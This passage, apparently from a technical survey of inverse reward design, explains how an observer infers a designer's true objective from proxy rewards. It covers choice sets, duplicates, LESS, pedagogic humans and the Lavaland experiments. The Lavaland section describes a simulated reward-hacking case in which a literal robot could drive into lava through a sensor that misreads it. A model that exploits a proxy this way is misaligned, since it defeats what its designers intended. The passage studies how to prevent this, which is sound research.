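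An observer can infer the wrong objective when a designer's mistake does not fit the assumed pattern. Suppose the designer wants the grass spared but accidentally leaves out the reward for arrival, and so hands over the idle proxy. Under the model at β = 1, each of the three designers who care about the yard would choose that proxy only 3.5% of the time, because it serves their objectives so badly, while the indifferent designer would choose it a third of the time. The observer therefore assigns probability 0.76 to the designer not caring what the robot does.

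### Approximating the normalising constant

In the yard example, the constant is a sum of three numbers. A realistic choice set may contain every possible combination of weights, and for each term in the sum the observer must solve a planning problem to work out how the robot would behave under a different proxy. The observer also needs a separate constant for each candidate true objective. By contrast, the constant that makes the posterior add up to one needs no extra planning.

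Mindermann and colleagues reduce the work by storing sample trajectories for each proxy. The robot's behaviour under a proxy does not depend on the designer's true objective, so the observer can score the same trajectories under every candidate objective. This still requires a plan for every proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use two approximations.

One approximation replaces the full choice set with a random sample of N proxies. It also adds the candidate objective itself to the sample, as though the designer could have handed it to the robot directly:

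$$\hat Z(w) = e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w} + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i}$$

Here φ_w is the feature vector that results from optimising w, and φ_i is the feature vector for the sampled proxy i. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues omitted β from the first term in the conference proceedings but included it in another version of their paper, as the softmax rule requires.

Adding each candidate objective to its own sum helped in experiments, and the yard example shows a likely reason. Suppose the random sample contains the dirt and idle proxies but not the grass proxy. For a designer who wants speed, the sum now lacks its largest term, so the dirt proxy looks like the best option and gets a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.259. The posterior for sparing the grass against speed falls from the correct 0.731 to 0.52, and the observer learns almost nothing. Adding the candidate restores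 the missing behaviour for the speed designer and raises the posterior to 0.65.

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int_{\xi} e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

Dividing e^(βw·φ̃) by this quantity gives Ziebart and colleagues' formula for a person who has demonstrated the task β times, with average features φ̃. The observer works out what the robot would do under the proxy in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Because β is higher for a more reliable designer, that designer's proxy counts as more demonstrations.

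This substitution can overstate the evidence when β is high. If the yard allows only three trajectories, one for each proxy, the approximation agrees with the exact model at β = 1. At β = 10, a designer who wants to spare the grass almost always picks the dirt proxy, while an indifferent designer picks it a third of the time. Under the exact model, a single choice of the dirt proxy therefore favours sparing the grass over indifference by three to one. The approximation treats that choice as ten demonstrations, each favouring sparing the grass by 2.1 to one. The combined odds are about 1,800 to one, enough to rule out indifference after a single choice.

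Both the exact posterior and the trajectory approximation are *invariant* to adding the same vector φ₀ to the features of every trajectory in the training environment. This addition gives every trajectory the same extra reward, so the robot's behaviour does not change. In the exact formula, the resulting factor of e^(βw·φ₀) cancels, as it does whenever every true value rises by the same amount. In the approximation, the trajectory sum gains a factor of e^(w·φ₀), which becomes e^(βw·φ₀) when the sum is raised to the power β, so it cancels too. Without this cancellation, the inference would favour objectives that give a high score to everything the robot could do. In the yard, an indifferent designer who valued every proxy at 10 would look far more probable than one who valued every proxy at 0, although both choose the same way.

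### Planning with an uncertain objective

A robot with a posterior over possible objectives can still drive into lava if it maximises expected reward, because this is the same as planning with the average of those objectives' weights. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar kind of terrain is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. The average is zero, so the robot treats the terrain as harmless and drives across it whenever that saves a little time.

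Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot prepare for the worst case. They draw a sample of objectives w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score under any of them is as high as possible:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at each step, so that one sampled objective can supply the worst case for lava and another for grass. The team found this version substantially more robust in preliminary trials. They suggest this is because a limited sample often lacks a single objective that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

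Planning for the worst case makes sense only if the scores have a common reference point. Suppose the robot is choosing between two routes, and someone shifts the features so that every objective gives the second route a score of zero. The first route then has a negative score under any objective that ranks the second higher, so the robot takes the second unless the first is better under every sampled objective. Shifting the features to put the first route at zero would bias the robot toward the first route instead. Worst-case planning therefore depends on these shifts, even though the inference does not.

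To deal with this, the team measured each objective's reward relative to a reference. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the average features of the behaviour the proxy produced in training, the robot falls back on that behaviour. The training reference worked best in their trials, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

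Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things that the designer did not foresee. In the unfamiliar terrain example, the robot keeps away whether the terrain is lava or gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and it would be greater in an environment with many harmless novelties. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies from several training environments, instead plans with the average objective, while *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the cautious approach.

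### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole procedure in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot crosses dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The team compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used one of the two approximations to infer a posterior and then planned for the worst case. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

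Two versions of the test gave the robot features that identified the terrain directly. In one, the robot had an indicator for lava, but the training maps contained no lava, so every weight on that indicator fitted the proxy equally well. The other version imitated *reward hacking*, in which a machine earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that followed its proxy literally could drive into lava if the proxy relied on the second sensor. Inverse reward design assigned equal probability to objectives based on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for the square that both sensors identified as the target.

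In both versions, the robots that used the inference touched lava less often than the literal robot. The paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers, and the chart's scale stops at 40% of runs.

In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, and each square instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The imagined designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. The team turned these values into a proxy in two ways. One was to fit a linear formula that predicted reward from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The other was to train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then give each label its reward.

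With the linear formula, the results were similar to those of the simpler tests. The cautious robot avoided lava even though nobody had given it a concept of lava, because many objectives that matched the proxy on familiar terrain penalised the unusual numbers that lava produced. This result is more impressive than the earlier ones because a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build a lava detector.

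All the robots did worse with the classifier. It had to give every lava square one of three familiar labels, and there was a good chance it would label at least one square a target. Planning with labels also made the inference harder, because the labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. Many real systems process their observations through a learned classifier before any reward applies, so this weaker result may be the more relevant one.

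Lavaland tests the inference and the cautious planning better than it tests the model of designers, because no human designer took part. In the simpler tests, the team picked proxies uniformly at random, and in the harder tests they wrote the rewards themselves. As the yard example shows, the robot stays uncertain about lava's weight as long as the designer judged proxies in an environment without lava, so the robot's success is not evidence that designers follow the softmax rule. The measure also favors caution, since a robot that never moved would touch no lava and get a perfect result. The reported rates do not show how often the robots reached the target or how far they went out of their way.

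### Asking the designer again

A robot that remains uncertain can ask for more information, the remedy Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to matter most. Mindermann and colleagues developed this remedy and illustrated it with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy only until the program picks the best ticket on the list, a $7 nonstop flight. She forgot to penalise overnight flights and didn't notice because the program never wrongly chose one, so it buys an overnight flight from the next list.

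Inverse reward design correctly leaves Alice's view of overnight flights open, but it cannot determine that view, because her proxy shows only which ticket she considers best. The program therefore offers her two new proxies that give no weight to stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither ticket, but she prefers the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

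Several choices from small sets can therefore reveal more than a single choice from a large set. A perfectly reliable designer who chooses once from 100 proxies reveals only which is best, while enough comparisons between pairs would reveal the complete ranking. The normalising constant is also easier to compute for small sets because it has only a few terms.

In simulations, asking as few as five questions about randomly chosen small sets led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did. Choosing questions that were likely to reveal the most improved the results further. However, the simulated designers answered by the same softmax rule that the program used to interpret their answers, so the experiments show how much the questions help when the model of the designer is right.

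### Reading a proxy in context

Inverse reward design resembles the way people interpret language. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions by considering what the speaker could have said instead. A speaker who knew all the apples were red would normally say so.

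*Rational speech act* models turn this into a calculation. They start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. If this listener hears "some", they consider "all the apples are red" and "only some of the apples are red" equally probable. If they hear "all", they are certain that all the apples are red. A speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it. If all the apples are red, the speaker says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third of the time. If only some are red, the speaker always says "some". A real listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "some" assigns a probability of 0.75 to only some of the apples being red.

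Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker and the proxy to the phrase. A robot that maximises the proxy as written is like the literal listener, and a robot that uses inverse reward design is like the listener who reasons about the speaker. For both the designer and the speaker, the meaning of a choice depends on the alternatives, which is why the normalising constant matters.

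The comparison is limited because the speaker and the designer have different goals. Speakers in these models choose words so that a listener will form the right belief. The designer in inverse reward design chooses a proxy to make a robot behave well in the training environment, and expects the robot to optimise it as written. Once designers learn that a robot will interpret their proxies, they have a reason to choose differently.

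### Designers who choose in order to inform

In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody were watching, but that people who know a robot is watching them to learn will often act more informatively.

Suppose the possible objectives in the yard are sparing the grass, speed and indifference, all equally probable at first, and the designer chooses proxies in proportion to how strongly each would convince the robot of the true objective. The indifferent designer now picks the idle proxy 62% of the time instead of a third, because it is the best sign of indifference. A robot that expects designers to choose this way will infer from the dirt proxy that sparing the grass is 3.4 times as probable as indifference, up from 2.1 times.

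Designers and robots that match each other in this way can communicate more efficiently, but a robot may not know what kind of designer it has. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a *literal* human, who acts on the objective directly, with softmax noise, from a *pedagogic* human, who acts to teach the robot the objective. A literal robot assumes its human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes its human is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse for a literal robot to have a pedagogic human or for a pedagogic robot to have a literal one.

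In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass walks on grass or pavement equally often. A pedagogic person who doesn't mind it always takes the grass, to show that it is acceptable. When a person walks on the pavement, a literal robot that started at 50:50 concludes with probability two thirds that the grass is off limits, while a pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. The pedagogic robot is wrong if the person was literal, didn't mind the grass, and happened to take the pavement.

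Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. In any task where the human and the robot share the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a pedagogic robot

The proof compares neighbouring pairs. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human is by definition at least as effective as a literal human, so pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3. A literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4. It follows that a robot that wrongly assumes the human is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the human is pedagogic.

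They then checked the ranking on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through small grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, which gave eight possible objectives. Some participants simply earned points, while others knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly so.

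Differences between people explain part of the result. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

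A more accurate model of people's behaviour does not always help a robot infer their objectives. The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did, but it led to no better inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an invented set of nine observations. The first of two models gives the observations four times the probability that the second does, but Bayes' rule gives the true objectives a higher probability under the second model (about 0.148) than under the first (0.125). The first model fits better because it more accurately predicts how often people take an action that only one objective could explain. That action identifies the objective however often people take it, so predicting its frequency correctly does not improve the inference.

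These people were demonstrating a task. Designers who write reward functions may teach more deliberately, because writing a reward is already an attempt to communicate, or less deliberately, because most expect the machine to optimise whatever they write. The proof also applies to proxies, provided that the designer and the robot share a payoff, and it makes the original model's literal designer the safer assumption. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar warning for a different problem, in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which of several options has the highest reward. If the person uses their choices purely as a code, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but if the robot decodes the choices differently from how the person meant them, its performance can be arbitrarily bad.

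## Which proxies could have been chosen: the choice set and how it is counted

A designer's choice of proxy is evidence about the true objective only relative to the other proxies the designer could have chosen. If the dirt proxy were the only one the designer could write, the designer would choose it whatever the true objective was, and an observer would learn nothing from the choice. If the designer could also have written the grass proxy, choosing the dirt proxy suggests that the designer wanted to spare the grass. The observer usually sees only the chosen proxy and has to assume the rest of the choice set.

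### Options and the behaviour they stand for

Jeon and colleagues call this kind of choice a *reward-rational choice* and describe it with a choice set and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to a probability distribution over robot trajectories. The person chooses by the softmax rule, and an option's value is the average true reward over its distribution of trajectories.

The grounding function is needed because the true objective scores trajectories, while the person may be choosing among sentences, buttons or reward functions.

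| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
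| Proxy | Any proxy the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that proxy |

The choice set limits what an observer can learn. Suppose a person compares two routes a robot could take to a goal, one across a rug and one around it, and prefers the one around it. The observer learns that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but learns nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it. If the person instead demonstrates the route around the rug, the observer also learns that the goal matters, because the person could have demonstrated a route that stopped short of it.

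The set of proxies a designer chooses from is implicit, whereas in a comparison the person sees every option and the observer knows what they were. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set lets the person search through far more options than anyone could list, but the observer may get the set wrong. The observer can include the wrong proxies, or include the right ones but count them badly.

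### Counting the same behaviour more than once

The plain softmax rule has a uniform base distribution, so its results depend on how many proxies lead to each behaviour. Suppose the grass proxy comes in ten versions that differ only in the size of the reward for arrival, and the robot crosses the grass under all of them. The table shows the effect in the yard at β = 1. The last column assumes that the only candidate objectives are sparing the grass and speed, with equal prior probability.

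| Choice set | Chance of a dirt proxy if the designer wants grass spared | Chance of a dirt proxy if the designer wants speed | Probability of sparing the grass, after seeing a dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy of each kind | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.731 |
| Ten versions of the grass proxy | 0.211 | 0.035 | 0.857 |
| Ten versions of the dirt proxy | 0.960 | 0.778 | 0.552 |

With ten versions of the grass proxy, the model predicts that a designer who wants the grass spared will usually send the robot across it. But choosing the dirt proxy is now stronger evidence that the designer wants the grass spared, because it means passing over ten proxies that a designer who wants speed would have liked. The extra versions raise the normalising constant more for the speed objective. A designer who wants speed values each one at 3, so the constant for that objective rises from 28.5 to 209. A designer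 who wants the grass spared values each at only 2, so the constant for that objective rises to 95.

Having n equivalent versions of a proxy is the same as having one version with n times the base weight, or with (log n)/β extra points of true value. Ten versions of the grass proxy are worth 2.3 extra points at β = 1, which outweighs the dirt proxy's one-point advantage. At β = 3 they are worth only 0.77 points, and the grass-sparing designer still picks the dirt proxy two thirds of the time. The effect on the inference is still large at β = 3, however, where the ten versions raise the odds in favour of sparing the grass from 20:1 to about 135:1.

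### Units

When the weights are continuous, proxies cannot be counted one by one, so how much each range of weights counts depends on the choice of units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues integrate over all possible proxy weights, which amounts to a uniform base distribution in whatever units the weights are expressed in.

Suppose a proxy has a single grass penalty, w, between 0 and 1, and the robot takes the dirt path whenever w is above 0.5. If w is uniform, half of the proxies lie below 0.5 and send the robot across the grass. If w² is uniform, only a quarter do. A designer might instead think in powers of ten and try penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the logarithm of w is uniform over that range, about 85% of the proxies lie below 0.5. Leaving out the idle proxy and keeping β at 1, an observer who sees a proxy that protects the grass infers that the designer wants the grass spared with probability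 0.73, 0.63 or 0.84 under these three conventions, respectively. Changing the range also changes the count. If w is uniform between 0 and 2, a quarter of the proxies lie below 0.5.

The invariance that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved does not help here, because it concerns adding a constant to the features, not rescaling the weights. Their trajectory approximation counts trajectories instead of proxies, so a yard with one dirt path and ten slightly different routes across the grass would bring the same problem back.

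### Red buses and blue buses

Sensitivity to duplicates follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that axiom, the designer who wants the grass spared must choose the dirt proxy 2.7 times as often as the original grass proxy, however many other versions of the grass proxy there are. Each new version therefore takes probability from both in the same proportion, although we would ordinarily expect it to compete only with the grass proxy.

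Economists usually illustrate the problem with buses. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes a traveller who cares only about travel time and can go by car or by bus, which take equally long. The softmax rule gives the car a probability of one half. If half the buses are red and half are blue, and an analyst lists them as separate options, the car's probability falls to one third, even though the colour of the buses should not affect whether the traveller drives.

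*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) explains that Debreu's original objection went further. A person offered any two of a red bus, a yellow bus and a train may choose each half the time, yet pick the train most often when offered all three. No assignment of strengths to the three options produces that pattern under Luce's axiom.

In Gul and colleagues' alternative, the *attribute rule*, a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Suppose the attribute "bus" has a strength of 3 and "train" has a strength of 2. If the options are one bus and one train, the probability of choosing the bus is 60%. If there are three buses of different colours, each has a probability of 20% and the train still has 40%. In the yard example, the designer first chooses a behaviour and then one of the proxies that produce it. The dirt proxy's probability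 returns to 0.705, and the ten grass proxies have a combined probability of 0.259.

Matějka and McKay's theory of rational inattention gives a similar result through the base distribution. If people know in advance that two buses will take equally long, they gain nothing by investigating both and can ignore one. Likewise, a designer who knows that the size of the arrival reward makes no difference to the route will treat the ten versions of the grass proxy as one, but a designer who has never run them can't know that they are duplicates and may consider each separately.

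Near-duplicates also affect reward models for language models, because candidate answers are often close copies. In voting theory, clones are a group of candidates that every voter ranks together, with no outsider between them. A voting rule satisfies *independence of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group, or which outsider wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts this condition to learning from human comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that standard Bradley–Terry training violates an approximate version of it. This training behaves much like the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, so extra copies of a weak rival help whoever beats it. A reweighted form of training satisfies the condition, provided that people's preferences change smoothly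 from one answer to a similar one.

### Giving less weight to crowded options

Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but most similar options differ slightly. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, soften the attribute rule to deal with this. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's softmax weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}$$

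Here R is the reward, φ(ξ) is the trajectory's features, and s measures similarity. In the experiments, s is a bell curve that peaks when two trajectories have the same features and falls as the features move apart. Its width, the *bandwidth*, sets how different two trajectories must be before they count as separate options.

Applying the same correction to the ten grass proxies gives each a total similarity of 10 and so a weight of e²/10. Their combined weight is e², the same as for a single grass proxy, which restores both the dirt proxy's 0.705 and the posterior of 0.731. For proxies that are similar but not identical, the correction depends on the bandwidth. Dividing by similarity changes nothing if the bandwidth is so small that ten slightly different proxies count as ten unrelated options, or so large that all proxies count as equally similar, and the result is then the ordinary softmax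 rule. Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically by fitting a smooth density to a sample of trajectories.

An experiment tested LESS on 77 people recruited online, who chose a route around an obstacle on a small grid. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more routes on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The sample is too small to show that LESS is exactly right, and the extra routes may have drawn a few people to the right. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

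When the choice set is crowded, inference with the softmax rule gives too little weight to some choices and too much to others. If a person picks an option with many similar alternatives, the normalising constant includes many other good options, so the choice looks like weak evidence, while a choice from a sparse region looks like strong evidence. The last two rows of the yard table show both errors.

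Whether LESS corrects it depends on how people choose. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the rule that the simulated people followed, LESS or softmax, gave the better inferences. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. They repeated the inference with different random samples of trajectories in the normalising constant, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample proxies. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers from single demonstrations when the samples held 100 trajectories or fewer. With larger samples, the two methods were equally consistent. When the team pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than softmax. The team could measure only consistency on the arm, not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true weights.

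### Similar proxies or similar behaviour

Bobu and colleagues did not have to choose between comparing options and comparing behaviours, because a route is both. Two proxies, however, can be similar in their formulas or in the robot behaviour they produce in the training environment.

One reason to compare proxies by behaviour is that their true value depends only on behaviour, and formulas are a poor guide to it. In the example with a single grass penalty, weights of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost identical but send the robot different ways, while 0.51 and 1 produce the same route. Comparing behaviour also removes the problem of units for the weights, because rewriting w as w² doesn't change where the robot goes. However, it creates a similar problem for the features. To measure the distance between two routes, someone has to decide how many seconds of delay count as much as one square of grass.

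The argument for counting formulas is that a designer may make mistakes while writing them. If there are ten ways to leave out a grass penalty and only one way to include it, a careless designer will leave it out more often. Merging the ten into one option would hide a reason why the robot might end up on the grass.

Under the random-error account of the softmax rule, the effect of duplicate proxies depends on how the designer judges them. A designer who watches the robot sees the same route ten times and makes one error of judgement about all ten proxies, while one who reads the code may make a separate error about each. With independent Gumbel errors at β = 1, the best-looking of ten equally good proxies appears 2.3 points better, on average, than a single one does, which is the same advantage that ten duplicates have under the softmax rule.

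Gul and colleagues argue that whether two objects are duplicates depends on the person choosing, not on the objects. Two buses are duplicates for a traveller who ignores colour, but not for one who cares about it. Similarly, whether ten proxies count as one depends on how designers work. Comparing proxies by their behaviour is the better default when designers test them, while their formulas matter more when designers don't. Two proxies can also be duplicates when the designer chooses between them and still behave differently later. In a yard without lava, a proxy that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same route, but an observer who merges them in the choice set must not assume that they will agree in the deployment environment.

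### Habits that look like values

Even a choice set without duplicates needs a base distribution, because designers choose some proxies more readily than others out of habit. An observer who leaves this out will mistake habit for preference. For example, the grass-sparing designer whose earlier projects all rewarded speed chooses the grass proxy 56% of the time and the dirt proxy 43% at β = 1. An observer who assumed a uniform base distribution would conclude that the designer valued the grass proxy about a quarter of a point more than the dirt proxy, when it is actually worth one point less.

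More observations of the same kind do not correct this. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options under limited attention, so that the log odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in true reward, β measures attention, and η is a default that favours one option regardless of reward. Suppose attention is the same for every pair and each option has its own default appeal, such as a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the choices perfectly, but the reward it recovers is β times the true reward plus the default appeal. Xing proves that passively collected comparisons cannot, in general, separate reward, attention and defaults, however many there are and whatever method analyses them.

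An observer of designers therefore needs outside information about the base distribution. One source is the proxies that designers with known aims write, although existing data limit what researchers can measure.

### When the observer assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examine what happens when the choice set an observer assumes differs from the person's actual one. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

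An observer, such as a robot, can assume a choice set that leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or does both. It also matters whether the best option in either set was available to the person. Freedman and colleagues considered only cases in which the observer's set includes the person's actual choice. If it does not, that choice has zero probability under the robot's model, and the robot should fall back on a safe policy.

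They ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch across four simulated 20-by-20 grids, where a robot had to reach a corner and some squares contained lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one random set of trajectories, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so a negative figure means the robot did better with the wrong set.

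| Observer's error | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out real options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Added unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Added unavailable options | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| Did both | No | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the robot often behaved as well with the wrong set as with the right one. The averages come from a minority of trials in which the error changed the robot's plan.

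The first two rows mirror each other because, if a person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the person's set with the observer's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely. This result requires errors in each direction to be equally common, so it does not apply to an observer who always leaves out the same options.

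The errors in the last row caused far more regret. It reached 24.7 in the worst trial, compared with 1.6 when the observer only added options and the best one was unavailable. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes through lava, and picked the slightly better one. The robot's set contained that route and only better ones, which were shorter and crossed less lava. The person therefore seemed to have picked the worst route available, so the robot inferred that the person liked long journeys and lava, the opposite of the truth.

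Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err on the side of a large choice set, because it is more likely to include the bad options that the person rejected. Their evidence comes from demonstrations in small grids, with simulated people who always chose the best available option, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to proxies. They also acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic. Their advice has a drawback for proxies, because a larger set with a uniform base distribution can contain more duplicates and more proxies that the designer never considered.

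### The proxy the designer never thought of

A proxy that never occurred to the designer is the hardest case for these models. If the observer's choice set includes it, the softmax rule treats it as if the designer had considered and rejected it.

Suppose a designer wants the grass spared but never thinks of adding a penalty for grass, and so considers only the grass and idle proxies. The grass proxy is clearly the better of the two, so the designer chooses it. An observer who knew that these were the only options considered would raise the probability that the designer wanted speed only from 0.5 to 0.52. An observer who wrongly assumes that the designer also considered the dirt proxy, and rejected it, would raise it to 0.73. This error grows with how reliable the observer believes the designer to be, and with β = 3 the probability reaches 0.95.

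Freedman and colleagues built a similar case from a realistic habit. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. This left the person one option, a long route through some lava. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This one false assumption led the robot to a badly wrong belief about the reward, with a regret of 0.666.

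Inverse reward design copes with forgotten lava only because the training environment contains none. Suppose it had contained a small patch that Alice, the engineer in the original example, failed to notice, and the robot drove over it. Because the choice set includes proxies with a lava penalty that would have made the robot go around the patch, an observer would take Alice's choice as a sign that she doesn't mind lava.

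The sampling approximation in inverse reward design adds each candidate objective to its own normalising constant. This makes a related assumption, that the designer could have chosen the true objective itself as the proxy. If the designer cannot put the true objective into code, the approximation counts an unavailable option as one the designer passed over.

Economists model overlooked options with *consideration sets*. A person first notices some of the options and then chooses only among those. Suppose every designer thinks of the grass and idle proxies, but only half think of the dirt proxy, whatever they want. An observer at β = 1 who sees a designer choose the grass proxy now gives speed a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.73, because the designer may not have thought of the dirt proxy. If the designer chooses the dirt proxy, the observer still gives sparing the grass a probability of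 0.73, since the designer must have thought of it. Uncertainty about which proxies a designer considered therefore weakens the evidence from obvious choices but not from unusual ones.

The proxies a designer ignored can carry some information. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* derives consideration sets from costly information, and finds that people will typically ignore many options altogether because these look too unpromising to investigate. Ignoring a proxy for that reason reflects what the designer wanted and expected, but if the proxy never came to mind, its absence reveals nothing about the true objective. We can't tell which of these happened from the chosen proxy alone.

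To use a consideration-set model, an observer needs to know how likely the designer was to think of each proxy, and the observer cannot infer that from a single proxy. The observer can avoid some of the guesswork by giving the designer a short list to choose from, as in active inverse reward design. The choice set is then known, as long as the designer looks at everything on the list.

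## Several proxies for one objective: the assumption of independent errors

An observer often has more than one proxy, because designers revise their reward functions and write new ones for new environments. If the errors in these proxies are independent, the observer can update the odds on each proxy in turn by multiplying. In the yard at β = 1, with sparing the grass and speed as the only candidates, a single dirt proxy multiplied the odds of sparing the grass by 2.7 and raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.731. A second, independent dirt proxy multiplies the odds by 2.7 again and raises the probability to 0.881, and ten such proxies would raise it to 0.99995.

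If the second proxy only repeats the reasoning behind the first, as when a designer pastes old code into a new file, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.731. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the designer did this, the probability should be 0.786.

Two proxies for the same objective tend to agree, even if their errors are independent, because both were chosen to represent that objective. Errors are independent if, once the true objective is fixed, the choice of one proxy carries no information about the choice of another. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer implicitly assumes independent errors.

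Even independent proxies can leave part of the true objective unknown. The yard has no lava, so dirt proxies cannot show whether the designer also wants lava avoided, however many there are.

### A separate proxy for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward function that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets the designer write a separate proxy w̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ, then combines them:

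$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Each factor is the single-proxy probability from inverse reward design, with its own normalising constant. The proxies can contradict one another and still support a common objective. A proxy written for a room without a vase may give vases any weight, because the factor for that room depends only on what the robot does there. The proxy for a room with a vase provides the information about how much vases matter.

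The paper assumes that the designer produces each proxy from the true objective and the current environment alone. Without this conditional independence, each factor in the likelihood would also depend on the other proxies, and the observer would need a model of how designers reuse their own work.

### What the user studies tested

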